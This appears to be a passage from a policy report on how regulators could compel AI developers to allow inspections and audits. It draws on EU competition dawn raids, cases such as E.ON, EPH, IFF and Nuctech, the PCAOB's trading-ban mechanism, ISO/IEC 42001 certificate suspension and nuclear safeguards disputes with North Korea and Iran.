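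The argument is stronger against the FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers (IVOs), because they would report directly to the government and so do much of a government inspector's work.

Even if a court agreed, it wouldn't necessarily strike down the audits. The developer would be entitled to a neutral review before any penalty, and both laws partly provide this because the authorities have to sue. In Illinois, the maximum penalty for a single violation doesn't rise while the judge considers the case. Under the FRONTIER Act it can rise every day, so the bill would be safer with the same pause in fines as a law on government inspectors.

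Private auditors also raise a constitutional question that government inspectors don't, because Congress can't simply hand its regulatory power to a private body. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court accepted a private company's role in running a federal telephone subsidy because the company remained subordinate to a federal agency. The IVOs should be able to meet that standard if they only assess and recommend, and leave penalties to officials and judges. A law that let an IVO ban a model on its own authority would be much harder to defend.

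### Grounds that limit access without defeating it

Even when inspectors have a valid warrant, a developer may have good reasons to restrict what they see or keep, most obviously to protect trade secrets. OSHA's rules let an employer identify areas that might reveal a trade secret. Inspectors still enter those areas, but they label what they collect there as confidential. The Constitution also offers some protection after the visit. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property, and that the government may owe compensation if it discloses them after promising confidentiality. For an AI developer, these protections support managed access to the weights but not a refusal to let inspectors test them.

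Legal privilege allows a company to withhold confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice, but not the underlying facts. A developer could keep back a lawyer's memo on whether a failed safety test broke the law, but would have to produce the test results, even if it had sent the lawyer a copy. Tests that lawyers commissioned to prepare for a lawsuit are the difficult cases. A judge or an independent lawyer can review disputed files while inspectors continue with everything else.

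OSHA inspectors also need the appropriate security clearance before they enter an area containing classified information, according to FindLaw's *Authority for inspection*, another part of the same regulations. A developer with defence contracts could insist on the same clearance. If the agency had no one who held it, the inspection could stall for months without any wrongdoing by the company.

The right against self-incrimination protects people but not companies. A developer can't use it to withhold its training logs, but an engineer can refuse to answer a question if the answer could lead to the engineer's own prosecution. Inspectors would then have to rely on the documents, or on colleagues at less risk of prosecution.

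## EU competition inspections: entry, obstruction and fines

A company in the EU can't turn away European Commission inspectors who arrive with a formal decision under competition law, whereas an American business can usually require a safety inspector to get a warrant first. If a company keeps the Commission's inspectors out, the Commission can fine it up to 1% of its turnover, add a penalty for each day the refusal lasts, and call on the national police for help. The Commission uses these powers against cartels and companies that abuse a dominant position. It can impose a larger fine on a developer that refuses access to an AI model, but it doesn't appear to have the right to enter the developer's building.

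### How an unannounced inspection works

*Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (Council of the European Union, 2003) allows the Commission to send inspectors with only a written authorisation, in which case the company may decline the visit without risking a fine for refusal. If the Commission orders the inspection by decision, the company must submit to it. The decision must state the subject, purpose and starting date of the inspection, the possible penalties, and the right to challenge the decision in the Court of Justice.

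The Commission consults the national competition authority before an inspection but doesn't have to warn the company, so staff often learn of it when the inspectors arrive. Lawyers call an unannounced inspection a "dawn raid". The inspectors can enter any business premises or vehicle, read and copy business records in any medium, seal rooms or files, and ask any member of staff to explain facts or documents. They can also search a manager's home for business records, but only with reasonable suspicion and a national judge's approval.

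The Regulation has no procedure for postponing a visit. A company can call its lawyers, but according to the European Commission's *Inspections explanatory note* (2021), the inspectors don't have to wait for them before entering and will accept only a short delay.

If the company resists, the member state must help the inspectors, using the police where appropriate. Some national laws require a judge to authorise this help, and the Commission can apply for it in advance. The judge checks that the decision is authentic and that the planned force is neither arbitrary nor excessive. The judge can ask why the Commission suspects the company, but can't demand the Commission's file or rule that the inspection is unnecessary. For example, a judge in Munich could stop the police from breaking open every safe in the building over a minor suspicion, but couldn't tell the Commission to send a written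 request instead. Only the EU courts can decide whether the inspection decision is lawful.

### Fines and daily penalties

The Commission can impose the 1% fine on a company that intentionally or negligently refuses an inspection ordered by decision, produces incomplete records, gives misleading answers or breaks a seal. To end a refusal, it can also impose a periodic penalty of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover.

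A company with a turnover of €20 billion would face a fine of up to €200 million and a periodic penalty of up to about €2.7 million a day. At that maximum rate, the daily penalties would match the maximum fine after 73 days, and they have no overall ceiling. The Commission can reduce the total once the company complies, so a company that has already refused for a month still has a reason to comply.

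The Commission must publish its decisions on these fines and penalties, including the company's name, which the AI Act doesn't require.

The maximum fine for breaking competition law itself is 10% of turnover. A company that expects to pay €2 billion for a cartel might therefore prefer a €200 million fine for hiding the evidence, if the Commission couldn't prove the cartel some other way.

### E.ON's broken seal

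In May 2006, Commission inspectors at the Munich headquarters of E.ON Energie, a German energy company, couldn't finish their work in one day, so they locked some documents in a room, put a seal on the door and took the key. According to Courthouse News, they didn't know that 20 master keys could also open the door. The next morning, the seal showed the "VOID" marks that appear when someone removes it. Crowell & Moring's *Fine of € 38 million (US$ 51 million) for Procedural Breach* also describes glue around the seal's edges, possibly because someone had tried to stick it back on.

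In January 2008 the Commission fined E.ON €38 million over a broken seal. EUbusiness reports that this was about 0.14% of the company's annual turnover, or roughly a seventh of the maximum. E.ON appealed and suggested several innocent causes: vibrations from the conference room next door, a strong cleaning product, high humidity, and a seal past its use-by date.

The EU's General Court, which hears such appeals first, rejected all of them in December 2010. According to Agence Europe's *E.ON fine for breaking seal upheld* (2010), the court held that the Commission could treat the broken seal as at least negligence, because E.ON should have taken all necessary measures to prevent tampering. E.ON could have posted a guard at the door or collected the master keys. A company can therefore be liable even if nobody knows who touched the seal.

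E.ON then appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. Advocate General Yves Bot, who advised the judges, thought the General Court had not properly exercised its own power to assess whether the fine was proportionate. He proposed annulling part of its judgment, as Agence Europe's *Broken seal* (2012) reports. The judges disagreed and confirmed the full fine in November 2012, according to the Court of Justice's *Judgment in Case C-89/11 P E.ON Energie AG v Commission* (2012).

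Andrea Redondo explains on a King's College London blog that the court considered a broken seal a serious infringement whether or not anyone had opened the room, because inspectors could no longer be sure that all the evidence was still there. The court also wanted fines for obstruction to be high enough to deter companies from breaking a seal and removing evidence to avoid a much larger fine.

An inspector could "seal" an AI model by recording a cryptographic fingerprint of its weights, which would change if anyone altered them. If a routine update overwrote the model overnight, the developer would have trouble defending itself by arguing that nobody meant any harm.

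### Blocked email accounts at EPH

Energetický a průmyslový holding (EPH), a Czech company, let the inspectors in but interfered with their access to its email. In November 2009, the inspectors told EPH to block the email accounts of four people in key positions by setting passwords that only the inspectors would know. Someone changed the password for one account on the first day, which let its owner use it again. An employee also told the IT department to divert incoming messages away from some of the blocked accounts, according to The Register's *If the COMMISH says block that email account, BLOCK IT!* (2014).

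In 2012 the Commission fined EPH and a subsidiary €2.5 million. According to Mondaq's *EU General Court upholds European Commission's dawn raid powers*, the Commission treated the access to the blocked account as negligent and the diversion of emails as intentional. The General Court dismissed the companies' appeal in November 2014.

The Commission's decision classified this conduct as a "refusal to submit to an inspection", according to the *Judgment of the General Court (Sixth Chamber), 26 November 2014* (2014). Competition law therefore covers constructive refusal without a separate offence. The case doesn't bind anyone interpreting the AI Act, but it supports the view that a developer can fail to give access even after handing over a login.

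The finding of negligence is also a warning for AI developers, because a company may intend to cooperate and still fail if nobody passes the inspectors' instructions to the people who run its systems. For example, if its chat messages are deleted automatically after 30 days, someone has to turn off the deletion as soon as an investigation begins.

### Deleted messages at IFF

International Flavors & Fragrances (IFF), an American company, responded more cooperatively to its employee's obstruction. In March 2023, the Commission inspected several fragrance companies over a suspected cartel and asked to see some IFF employees' phones. While reviewing them, it found that a senior employee had deleted WhatsApp messages exchanged with a competitor, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines International Flavors & Fragrances €15.9 million for deleting WhatsApp messages*.

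The Commission concluded that the employee had intentionally deleted the messages during the inspection. It held IFF responsible because companies have a duty of "active cooperation" under the Regulation, according to the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the Commission's decision to fine IFF* (2024). A company doesn't meet that duty if it does nothing while its staff destroy evidence.

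Malay Mail (2024) reports that IFF immediately acknowledged the facts and helped the Commission recover the deleted data. The Commission still fined it €15.9 million in June 2024. The company's help appears to have reduced the fine, and the law firm Steptoe presents the case that way in *High cost of obstruction and benefits of cooperation*. No court appears to have reviewed the decision.

The Commission took about 15 months to fine IFF, 20 months to fine E.ON and more than two years to fine EPH. An AI developer could release several models in that time. None of the three companies shut the inspectors out altogether, so the cases provide little evidence of whether daily penalties and the police would overcome a flat refusal.

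### Nuctech and data held in China

A company may also argue that another country's law forbids it to cooperate. Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, made this argument after the Commission inspected its offices in Poland and the Netherlands in April 2024. The Commission was acting under the Foreign Subsidies Regulation, which covers subsidies from non-EU governments that distort the EU market. The regulation gives the Commission inspection powers equivalent to those in competition law.

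The inspectors asked for the mailboxes of several employees who were Chinese citizens. Nuctech's European companies replied that the emails were on their parent company's servers in China. The Commission insisted on access by 27 May. On 29 May the companies asked the General Court to annul the inspection decision and to suspend both the decision and the requests for data until it ruled.

In August 2024, the president of the EU General Court refused to grant any suspension in *Nuctech Warsaw Company Limited and Nuctech Netherlands v Commission* (2024). He reasoned that the Commission must be able to request information held abroad about conduct that affects the EU market, because otherwise companies in the EU would have a reason to store their data outside the EU to frustrate investigations.

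The companies also had very little evidence for their claim about Chinese law. According to the order, they had not:

- explained why they couldn't reach the emails, for instance from laptops connected to the Chinese servers;
- shown that the Chinese criminal provisions covered the data in question;
- shown that they had sought permission from the Chinese authorities to transfer it;
- suggested another way to provide the information without breaking Chinese law.

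The president added that EU law, not Chinese law, determines whether the inspection decision is valid. A company can't invalidate the decision just by citing a foreign prohibition.

Nuctech appealed, and on 21 March 2025 the vice-president of the Court of Justice also refused to suspend the inspection. According to Simmons & Simmons' *FSR and Nuctech* (2026), this was mainly because the companies hadn't shown that compliance would cause serious and irreparable harm. The vice-president regarded possible Chinese fines as essentially a financial loss. The companies had also warned of criminal penalties and lost licences, but the evidence for these was too weak or the risk too uncertain.

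Both orders concern only whether to suspend the inspection while the main case continues. The General Court held a hearing on 14 April 2026 but had not ruled by mid-June. The dispute over the emails did not stop the Commission from opening an in-depth investigation of Nuctech in December 2025.

A month after the hearing, China's justice ministry announced that no organisation or individual may comply with the EU's measure or help to carry it out (Xinhua, *China says EU's probe into Chinese company constitutes unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction*, 2026). The announcement gives Nuctech much better evidence of a conflict between the two legal systems, but it may not help the company get the inspection decision annulled, because the president held in 2024 that the court must judge the decision on the facts known when the Commission adopted it. The announcement would probably matter more if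 the Commission tried to fine Nuctech for withholding the emails after May 2026.

An American AI developer could face a similar conflict if US export controls barred it from sharing a model's weights with European officials. Under the reasoning in the 2024 order, the developer would need to identify the rule, show that it covered the weights, and apply for a licence. The developer should also offer an alternative, such as letting the Commission's experts test the model on servers in the United States. An informal request from the White House, like the one reported in September 2026 about British testers, would be a weaker defence than a legal prohibition.

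### Inspections under the Digital Services Act

The Commission has a similar power over the largest online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million users a month in the EU. Article 69 of the Digital Services Act, which Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)* reproduces, lets inspectors enter a provider's premises, copy and seal records, and question its staff. They can also require the company to give them access to its algorithms and IT systems and explain how they work. Refusing an inspection can lead to a fine of up to 1% of annual turnover and to periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

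The Commission doesn't appear to have announced any inspection under Article 69. In *Parliamentary question*, Virkkunen (2025) described how the Commission had enforced the Act and mentioned formal proceedings, information requests, orders to retain data and discussions with companies, but no inspections. The Commission may have got what it needed by those means, or it may have carried out an inspection without announcing it. Either way, there is no public record of how a platform would respond to one.

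Inspectors can also visit other businesses likely to know about a suspected breach. This could include an AI company that supplies a chatbot to a large social network. But the inspection would have to concern the network's duties under the Digital Services Act, so the Commission couldn't use it to check the AI company's safety more generally.

The Digital Markets Act, which regulates the most powerful technology companies, gives the Commission another power to inspect. By May 2024 the Act applied to six companies, including Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, according to Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *What to expect during dawn raids under the DMA, the DSA* (2024). OpenAI and Anthropic were not among them.

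### What the Commission lacks for AI models

| | Competition law | Digital Services Act | Article 92 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry to premises | Yes | Yes | No apparent power |
| On-the-spot questions to staff | Yes | Yes | No apparent power |
| Seals on rooms or records | Yes | Yes | No apparent power |
| Police help against a refusal | Yes | Yes | None provided |
| Technical access | Business records in any medium | Algorithms and IT systems | The model itself, including source code and weights |
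| Maximum fine for refusal | 1% of turnover | 1% of turnover | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Daily penalty | Up to 5% of average daily turnover | Up to 5% of average daily turnover | Doubtful |

The Commission can therefore examine an AI model more closely than it can examine most companies' products, but it has fewer ways to find out what the developer's staff knew about the model. It can't make up for this by inspecting the developer under competition law. If it suspected OpenAI of fixing prices with a rival, it could send inspectors to the company's EU offices, but it could use the information they collected only for that investigation.

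The best argument for extending the inspection powers to AI developers is that people can destroy evidence. The IFF employee deleted messages while the inspectors were there, and an employee who receives a written request with a two-week deadline has far more time to do so. Suppose a developer's engineers warned in internal messages that a model could evade its safeguards. Those messages would show that the company knew about the problem even if tests did not reveal it. The current limit on the Commission's powers is also hard to explain, since it may question a social network's engineers about a recommendation algorithm but not an AI developer's engineers about a frontier model.

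The main practical objection is that many of these engineers don't work in Europe. Inspectors who arrived unannounced at an American developer's Dublin office might find mostly sales staff and lawyers. Under the General Court's reasoning in *Nuctech*, the inspectors could ask for whatever those employees could reach from their laptops, but few sales staff are likely to have access to the model weights.

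A surprise inspection is also less useful for testing a model than for finding a cartel's emails, because the tests can take weeks and often need help from the company's engineers. The inspectors' right to copy records would be dangerous if it extended to the model's weights, so any new power of entry should require the weights to stay on the developer's machines.

A clear power to impose daily penalties would be simpler to add and probably more useful. It would put pressure on a developer wherever it kept its models and staff, and the Commission could use it while the developer was still refusing. The European Parliament and the member states would have to amend the AI Act to create it.

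They might also need a higher rate than competition law allows. A 30-day refusal would cost a developer with annual turnover of €20 billion at most about €82 million, compared with revenue of more than €1.6 billion over the same period. The developer might accept that cost to launch on time, as it might with the FRONTIER Act's daily fine.

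## Missed audits that count towards suspension: stock listings and certificates

The European Commission has to show that a company was at least negligent before fining it for obstructing an inspection, but US securities law can bar a foreign company from American stock markets without finding anyone at fault. If a foreign government keeps US inspectors away from the company's auditor for two years in a row, the company's shares can no longer trade in the US, even if the company had no objection to the inspection. Private certifiers, which check how companies manage areas such as quality, security or AI, suspend a client's certificate if the client doesn't allow its regular audit by the deadline.

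### Why US inspectors could not examine Chinese auditors

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, to inspect the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, read the working papers and ask the accountants how they checked the figures. Foreign accounting firms that audit US-listed companies must accept these inspections too.

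Many Chinese companies sell shares in New York but use auditors in mainland China or Hong Kong. Fried and Groswald Ozery (2024) point out in *The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable (HFCA) Act* that China, unlike other countries, refused until recently to let local audit firms share their materials with foreign regulators. An auditor's papers can contain information that a government would rather keep from foreign regulators, such as which public bodies buy a company's software.

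This left the accounting firms in much the same position as Nuctech in the EU, since obeying the foreign regulator could mean breaking Chinese law. In 2012, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, brought a case against the Chinese affiliates of the largest accounting networks for withholding papers. Four of them settled in 2015 for $500,000 each, but the PCAOB still couldn't inspect them regularly.

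### How missed years lead to a trading ban

The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which became law in December 2020, threatened the companies that hired these auditors. It works in three steps.

1. The PCAOB determines that it can't "inspect or investigate completely" the accounting firms in a particular place because of a position taken by a foreign authority.
2. The SEC identifies the listed companies that used one of those firms to audit their annual accounts.
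3. If this happens for enough consecutive years, the SEC must ban trading in the company's shares, both on stock exchanges and in private "over-the-counter" deals between brokers.

Congress originally set the period at three years, as Flook explains in *House bill would require yearly PCAOB inspections for audits of China-based companies*. It cut this to two in December 2022. If the PCAOB made its determination in December 2021, a company's accounts for 2021, filed in early 2022, would count as the first missed year. The ban would then begin in 2024 under the original rule, after the accounts for 2023 were filed, or in 2023 under the shorter rule.

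The word "completely" means a government cannot stop the count by showing inspectors only some of the papers. AI rules could use the same word, so that a developer would still miss its inspection if it offered black-box access when the law required the weights.

The Act doesn't require evidence that a company's accounts are wrong. It also makes no exception for a company that wants its auditor to cooperate, although the company can look for another one. In July 2022, Nicodemus (2022) reported that Chinese companies were trying to comply with the Act or avoid it.

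### From the 2021 determination to access in 2022

In December 2021 the PCAOB made two determinations, one for mainland China and one for Hong Kong. About 200 listed companies faced a trading ban if nothing changed.

On 26 August 2022 the PCAOB signed an agreement with China's securities regulator and finance ministry (PCAOB, 2022). The PCAOB alone would choose which firms and audits to inspect, according to The Accountant. The PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, said the agreement also promised complete access to working papers and audit staff, with "no loopholes and no exceptions" (Brasseur, 2022, *‘A step in the process’*). But the board called the agreement only a first step, which it would have to test before deciding in December whether China had complied (PCAOB, 2022).

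Inspectors arrived in Hong Kong in September. Williams warned publicly that anything less than complete access would violate the agreement (Accounting Today, *Top PCAOB audit watchdog issues fresh warning on China inspections*). On 15 December the board announced that it had obtained complete access, and it vacated both determinations, "to the surprise of many" (Cooley PubCo, *Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act*).

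The count therefore went back to zero before any company reached even the shorter limit. Chinese shares in the US rose on the news, according to CFO Dive, although Williams stressed that access was not "a clean bill of health" for the audit firms.

In the first inspections, the PCAOB found deficiencies in seven of the eight audits it reviewed, a rate it called "unacceptable", according to Compliance Week's *All Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act articles*. A deficiency means that the auditor hasn't done enough to support its opinion, not necessarily that the company's accounts are false. By the end of November 2023, the PCAOB had also fined three Chinese firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million, according to its *All International Updates*. The long refusal to allow inspections had evidently hidden real problems, whatever the motive.

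### How far the threat explains the change

Williams said the access was possible only because of the leverage Congress had created. She had some interest in saying so, since her agency wanted to keep that leverage. A week after announcing the access, she applauded Congress for shortening the period to two years (PCAOB, 2022).

The order of events supports her view. Years of talks and a case against the accounting firms had not produced regular inspections, but China agreed to them less than two years after Congress passed the Act and about eight months after the determinations. No other obvious change in American policy explains the timing as well.

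The two-year limit became law only after the inspectors had got in, so it can't have been the direct cause. But the Senate had passed a bill with the same limit in June 2021, so Chinese officials knew they might have less time than the Act then gave them.

China also had its own reasons to settle. Its economy was slowing in 2022, the American share prices of its technology companies had fallen sharply, and a mass delisting would have cut those companies off from American investors. These reasons explain why the threat of a trading ban worked. It would have had much less effect on a government that didn't care whether its companies could raise money in New York.

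The departure of some companies is a more serious reason to doubt that the threat gave inspectors access to everything. On 12 August 2022, two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Their audit papers were probably among the most sensitive. The threat may therefore have obtained access to most companies' papers partly by driving out the companies China least wanted inspected.

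The threat was probably necessary, then, but its effect depended on how much China valued American capital. Britain could copy this approach for AI with a law that bars a developer from the UK after two consecutive major releases without testing by AISI, whatever the reason. The developer would then have a strong reason to lobby Washington if the White House told it to keep British testers out. But Britain would be in a weaker position, because giving up British customers may be easier for a developer than giving up American investors would be for a Chinese technology company.

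### The position in 2026

The PCAOB's page *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* listed no determinations in effect in December 2025. The board must reconsider at least once a year whether the facts justify one. The PCAOB must also work constantly to maintain its access. In October 2026 its new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China, where he observed inspections in Shanghai and met senior officials in Beijing. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) reports that this was the first such visit by a head of the PCAOB, and that it came as Washington was scrutinising the 2022 agreement more closely. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reports that the American side again said it would not lower its inspection standards.

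If China withdrew access and the PCAOB made a new determination in December 2026, 2026 and 2027 would be the two missed years, and the ban would probably begin in the spring of 2028. That would give a company little time to rebuild its financing, but a frontier developer could release several generations of models before then. An AI law would therefore have to count by weeks or individual releases instead of years.

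It would also need a rule on resetting the count. The stock-listing rule counts only consecutive missed years, so a government could in principle block inspections one year, allow them the next and reset the count. An AI developer could do the same by allowing tests of only every second model. A limit on missed tests within a fixed period, such as two in any 18 months, would prevent this.

### How certifiers suspend a certificate

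A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and checks that a company uses to run some part of its work. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes standards for these systems, often with its electrical counterpart, the IEC, but doesn't certify anyone. A company chooses and pays a private certification body to certify it, and accreditation bodies check the certifiers.

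The certifiers follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, and *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 9* (2021), from the accreditation body IAS, sets out the standard's rules on audits. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit in each of the first two and a recertification audit before it expires. The first surveillance audit must take place within 12 months of the decision to grant the certificate. After that, the company needs at least one each calendar year, except in recertification years.

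A surveillance audit doesn't have to cover the whole management system, but it must include work on site. The auditors look at complaints, changes in the company and whether it has fixed earlier problems. They agree the dates with the company in advance, and the company can object to a member of the audit team for a valid reason.

If the company doesn't allow audits at the required frequency, the certifier has to suspend the certificate, which is then temporarily invalid. The certifier restores it once the company resolves the problem. If the company doesn't resolve it, the certifier withdraws the certificate or narrows its scope, for example by removing one office. According to a note in the standard, most suspensions would not exceed six months, but this is not an absolute limit.

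Certifiers word their rules differently. BSI's *Understanding the status of your certification* repeats the standard almost exactly, while DNV's *Procedure for suspension and withdrawal of certificate* says only that DNV "may" start a suspension when a client doesn't allow an audit as scheduled. That wording leaves room for judgment, which is useful when something like a flood prevents an audit but risky because the client pays the certifier. A certifier that was too lenient could get into trouble with its accreditation body. ALS's *Suspension or Withdrawal or Scope Reduction* says the accreditation body can also instruct a certifier to suspend or withdraw a certificate.

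A company can also lose its status through no fault of its own. NIST's *Suspension* reproduces the official definition of suspension, which includes cases where the certifier has temporarily stopped doing that type of assessment.

### AI certificates under ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies this approach to companies that develop or use AI. A company must assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, decide who is responsible for them, carry out internal audits and keep improving its procedures. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds rules for certifiers, including what their auditors must know about AI and how much time they need for an audit. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, so the same rules on surveillance and suspension apply.

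Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from the American certifier Schellman. If Anthropic has passed its surveillance audits, the certificate should last until about January 2028. Google and Microsoft have also obtained certificates for some of their AI products and cloud services.

Such a certificate is weak evidence of whether a particular model is dangerous. The auditors check the company's procedures by interviewing staff, observing work and reading a sample of records. Like the Illinois auditors, they wouldn't normally repeat the company's own tests of its models. A developer could therefore keep its certificate while refusing to give an outside evaluator the model's weights. IAS notes that these audits are not legal compliance audits, so a certificate can't replace the audit that Illinois will require.

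Confidentiality could still prevent a certifier from doing its work. Under ISO/IEC 27006-1, the equivalent standard for information security certifiers, a certifier must ask the client before the audit whether it will withhold any records as too sensitive. If the certifier can't do a proper audit without those records, the audit has to wait until the client agrees to give access. An AI certifier should ask the same question before it accepts a client, because a dispute over training records is easier to settle at that point than halfway through the audit.

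### A postponed audit with dates

Suppose a developer receives an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate on 15 March 2026. It must have its first surveillance audit by 15 March 2027, and agrees to schedule it for the first week of February. In January it asks for a later date because its safety staff are busy with a launch.

If the certifier moves the visit to 8 March, nothing happens to the certificate. If the developer insists on May, it will miss the deadline, and the certifier should suspend the certificate in mid-March. The developer then can't use the certificate, the certification logo or any statement that it is certified, as DQS's *Maintenance of certifications* explains. If the auditors visit in mid-May and find no serious problems, the certifier can restore the certificate, perhaps by the end of the month, about ten weeks after suspending it.

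If the developer keeps putting off the visit, the certifier will normally withdraw the certificate or reduce its scope by about 15 September. International rules on transfers prevent the developer from taking a suspended certificate to a more relaxed certifier. It could apply to a new certifier, but would need a full two-stage initial audit.

A natural disaster or similar emergency could change these dates, but a busy launch schedule wouldn't. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF) has allowed an extra six months for the first surveillance audit in exceptional circumstances, apparently meaning the Covid-19 pandemic. Under that exception, the developer would have until 15 September 2027 before suspension, and IAF says the suspension could last longer than six months.

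The developer has more room to delay its second surveillance audit. Audits in January 2027 and December 2028 would put one in each calendar year but leave almost two years between them. A careful certifier wouldn't accept that gap, because the standard also calls for an audit in each of the first two years after certification, which points to an earlier date for the second audit.

### Unannounced audits of medical-device makers

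ISO/IEC 17021-1 also allows certifiers to audit clients at short notice or unannounced to investigate complaints, respond to changes or follow up on a suspension. Certifiers must tell clients in advance under what conditions they may do this. In some programmes, a client that refuses an unannounced audit can have its certificate suspended, according to GlobalSTD's *Motives of Suspension of Certification*.

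In the EU, a company that makes pacemakers needs a certificate from a "notified body", an organisation, often a private company, that a member state has authorised to assess products. The Medical Device Regulation, as adopted in 2017, requires the notified body to audit the manufacturer at least once every 12 months and to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years. The notified body plans the surprise visits but can't show the manufacturer the plan. At each surprise visit, it must test a sample of devices or check the manufacturing process to see whether the products match the approved design.

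A notified body doesn't have a public inspector's power to force its way in, so it has to secure access in its contract before it needs it. In 2013 the Commission recommended several terms for these contracts:

- The manufacturer must tell the notified body when it won't be making the devices, so that auditors don't arrive at an idle factory.
- The notified body can also visit important suppliers and subcontractors without notice.
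- If auditors need a visa, the manufacturer must give them an invitation with the dates left blank.
- The notified body can end the contract as soon as it no longer has assured access for unannounced visits.

These terms deal with practical obstacles that a right of access alone would not remove. The rule on suppliers would be particularly useful for AI, because many developers train their models in data centres that belong to someone else. An auditor's contract with the developer doesn't bind the cloud company that runs the data centre, so the developer would have to get that company's agreement to visits before signing with the auditor.

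An AI audit contract could also require the developer to say when a large training run is under way and to keep a test account ready for evaluators. If the account wasn't ready, the auditor could cite a specific breach instead of arguing about whether the delay was reasonable.

### What each loss costs

| | US stock listing | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | EU medical-device certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
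| What the company loses | Trading in its shares on US markets | The right to present itself as certified | The right to place the devices concerned on the EU market |
| What it can still do | Run its business and list elsewhere, for example in Hong Kong | Train, release and sell its models | Sell in other countries if their rules allow it |
| How it can recover | Hire an auditor the PCAOB can inspect; a second ban lasts at least five years | Pass the missed audit, or apply again after withdrawal | Satisfy the notified body, or obtain a new certificate |

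Losing a US listing can hurt a company even if nobody has questioned its products, because its shares become harder to sell and new money becomes harder to raise. It also hurts investors who did nothing to obstruct the inspectors. The threat of delisting would have little direct effect on an AI developer that raises its money privately. Losing a medical-device certificate cuts off sales, as an FDA import alert does, although the notified body must consider whether suspension or withdrawal is proportionate.

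A developer that loses its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate mainly loses customers who require one. For example, a bank that had promised its regulator to buy only from certified suppliers would have to ask for an exception or switch suppliers. Most people who use a chatbot will never check whether its developer is certified. A certifier has to confirm a certificate's status to anyone who asks, but the developer generally has no duty to tell the public that it has lost one.

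Neither the EU AI Act nor the Illinois audit law requires an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, so a developer under either law can give one up and keep operating. It can also request the suspension itself. If a visit seemed likely to expose a serious problem just before a launch, the developer might choose to lose use of the certification logo for ten weeks rather than receive a written finding that its customers could ask to read.

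A legislature could change this calculation without writing its own technical standard. It could bar public bodies from buying AI from a developer whose certificate is suspended, or make a valid certificate a condition of releasing a model. The second option would be much stronger, but it would give private certifiers a say over which models reach the market, and current audits of company procedures aren't thorough enough to justify that.

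A developer could also unintentionally give its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate some legal force by promising to maintain it in the safety framework it publishes under Illinois law. If the developer then lost the certificate because it had kept the certification auditors out, its Illinois auditor would have to report the loss if it was a material deviation from the framework. The Attorney General could then sue over the broken promise.

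## Arms-control inspections and the AI treaty drafts modelled on them

When a government refuses international inspectors, other governments have to decide how to respond, because no regulator can fine it or revoke a certificate. Some of those governments may be its allies. Inspectors have faced long refusals under nuclear treaties, and the researchers drafting international agreements on AI have borrowed many of those treaties' rules.

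### North Korea's refusal in 1993

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), each of these countries signs a safeguards agreement, declares its material and accepts routine inspections. If these don't give the agency enough information, it can request a special inspection, which can cover additional places.

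North Korea's agreement had been in force for less than a year when inspectors found inconsistencies in what it had declared. The agency asked to see two sites that seemed connected to nuclear waste storage, and North Korea refused, according to an IAEA account of the dispute. On 9 February 1993 the agency's Director General, Hans Blix, formally requested access. North Korea refused again, saying the sites were military and unrelated to its nuclear programme.

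According to a later IAEA report, the agency's board, which represents member governments, decided on 25 February that access was "essential and urgent". Under the safeguards agreement, that decision required North Korea to give access without delay, even if it took the dispute to arbitration.

On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the IAEA's board found it in non-compliance and decided to report it to the UN Security Council. The board also found that the agency was "not able to verify that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material, according to the IAEA report to the Council. Under the agreement, this inability to verify was enough for a referral, so the board didn't have to prove that North Korea was building a bomb. An AI law could use the same test to let a regulator refer a developer's refusal to a higher authority without first showing that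 a model was dangerous.

In a statement on 8 April, the UN Security Council (1993) first encouraged more talks. On 11 May, 13 weeks after the formal request, it adopted resolution 825, which called on North Korea to comply and asked Blix to keep consulting it, according to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1993). The resolution imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, but in November Blix told the UN General Assembly that the country was still refusing inspections, the Los Angeles Times' *N. Korea Still Suspected of Making Nuclear Arms* (1993) reported. On 21 March 1994, the IAEA board found North Korea in "further non-compliance", as recorded in *Completion of inspections urged*, a summary of the UN's work on the dispute.

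In October 1994 North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and new reactors. The deal postponed the inspections needed to establish North Korea's past nuclear activities, and the International Atomic Energy Agency never carried out the special inspection it had requested. The freeze lasted about eight years, so the pressure on North Korea achieved something. But North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

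### Iran's restrictions since June 2025

Iran's restrictions began with a visit that an attack prevented. On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a new uranium enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors were due there the next day. Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June, so the inspectors never arrived, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). The IAEA still doesn't know exactly where the plant is.

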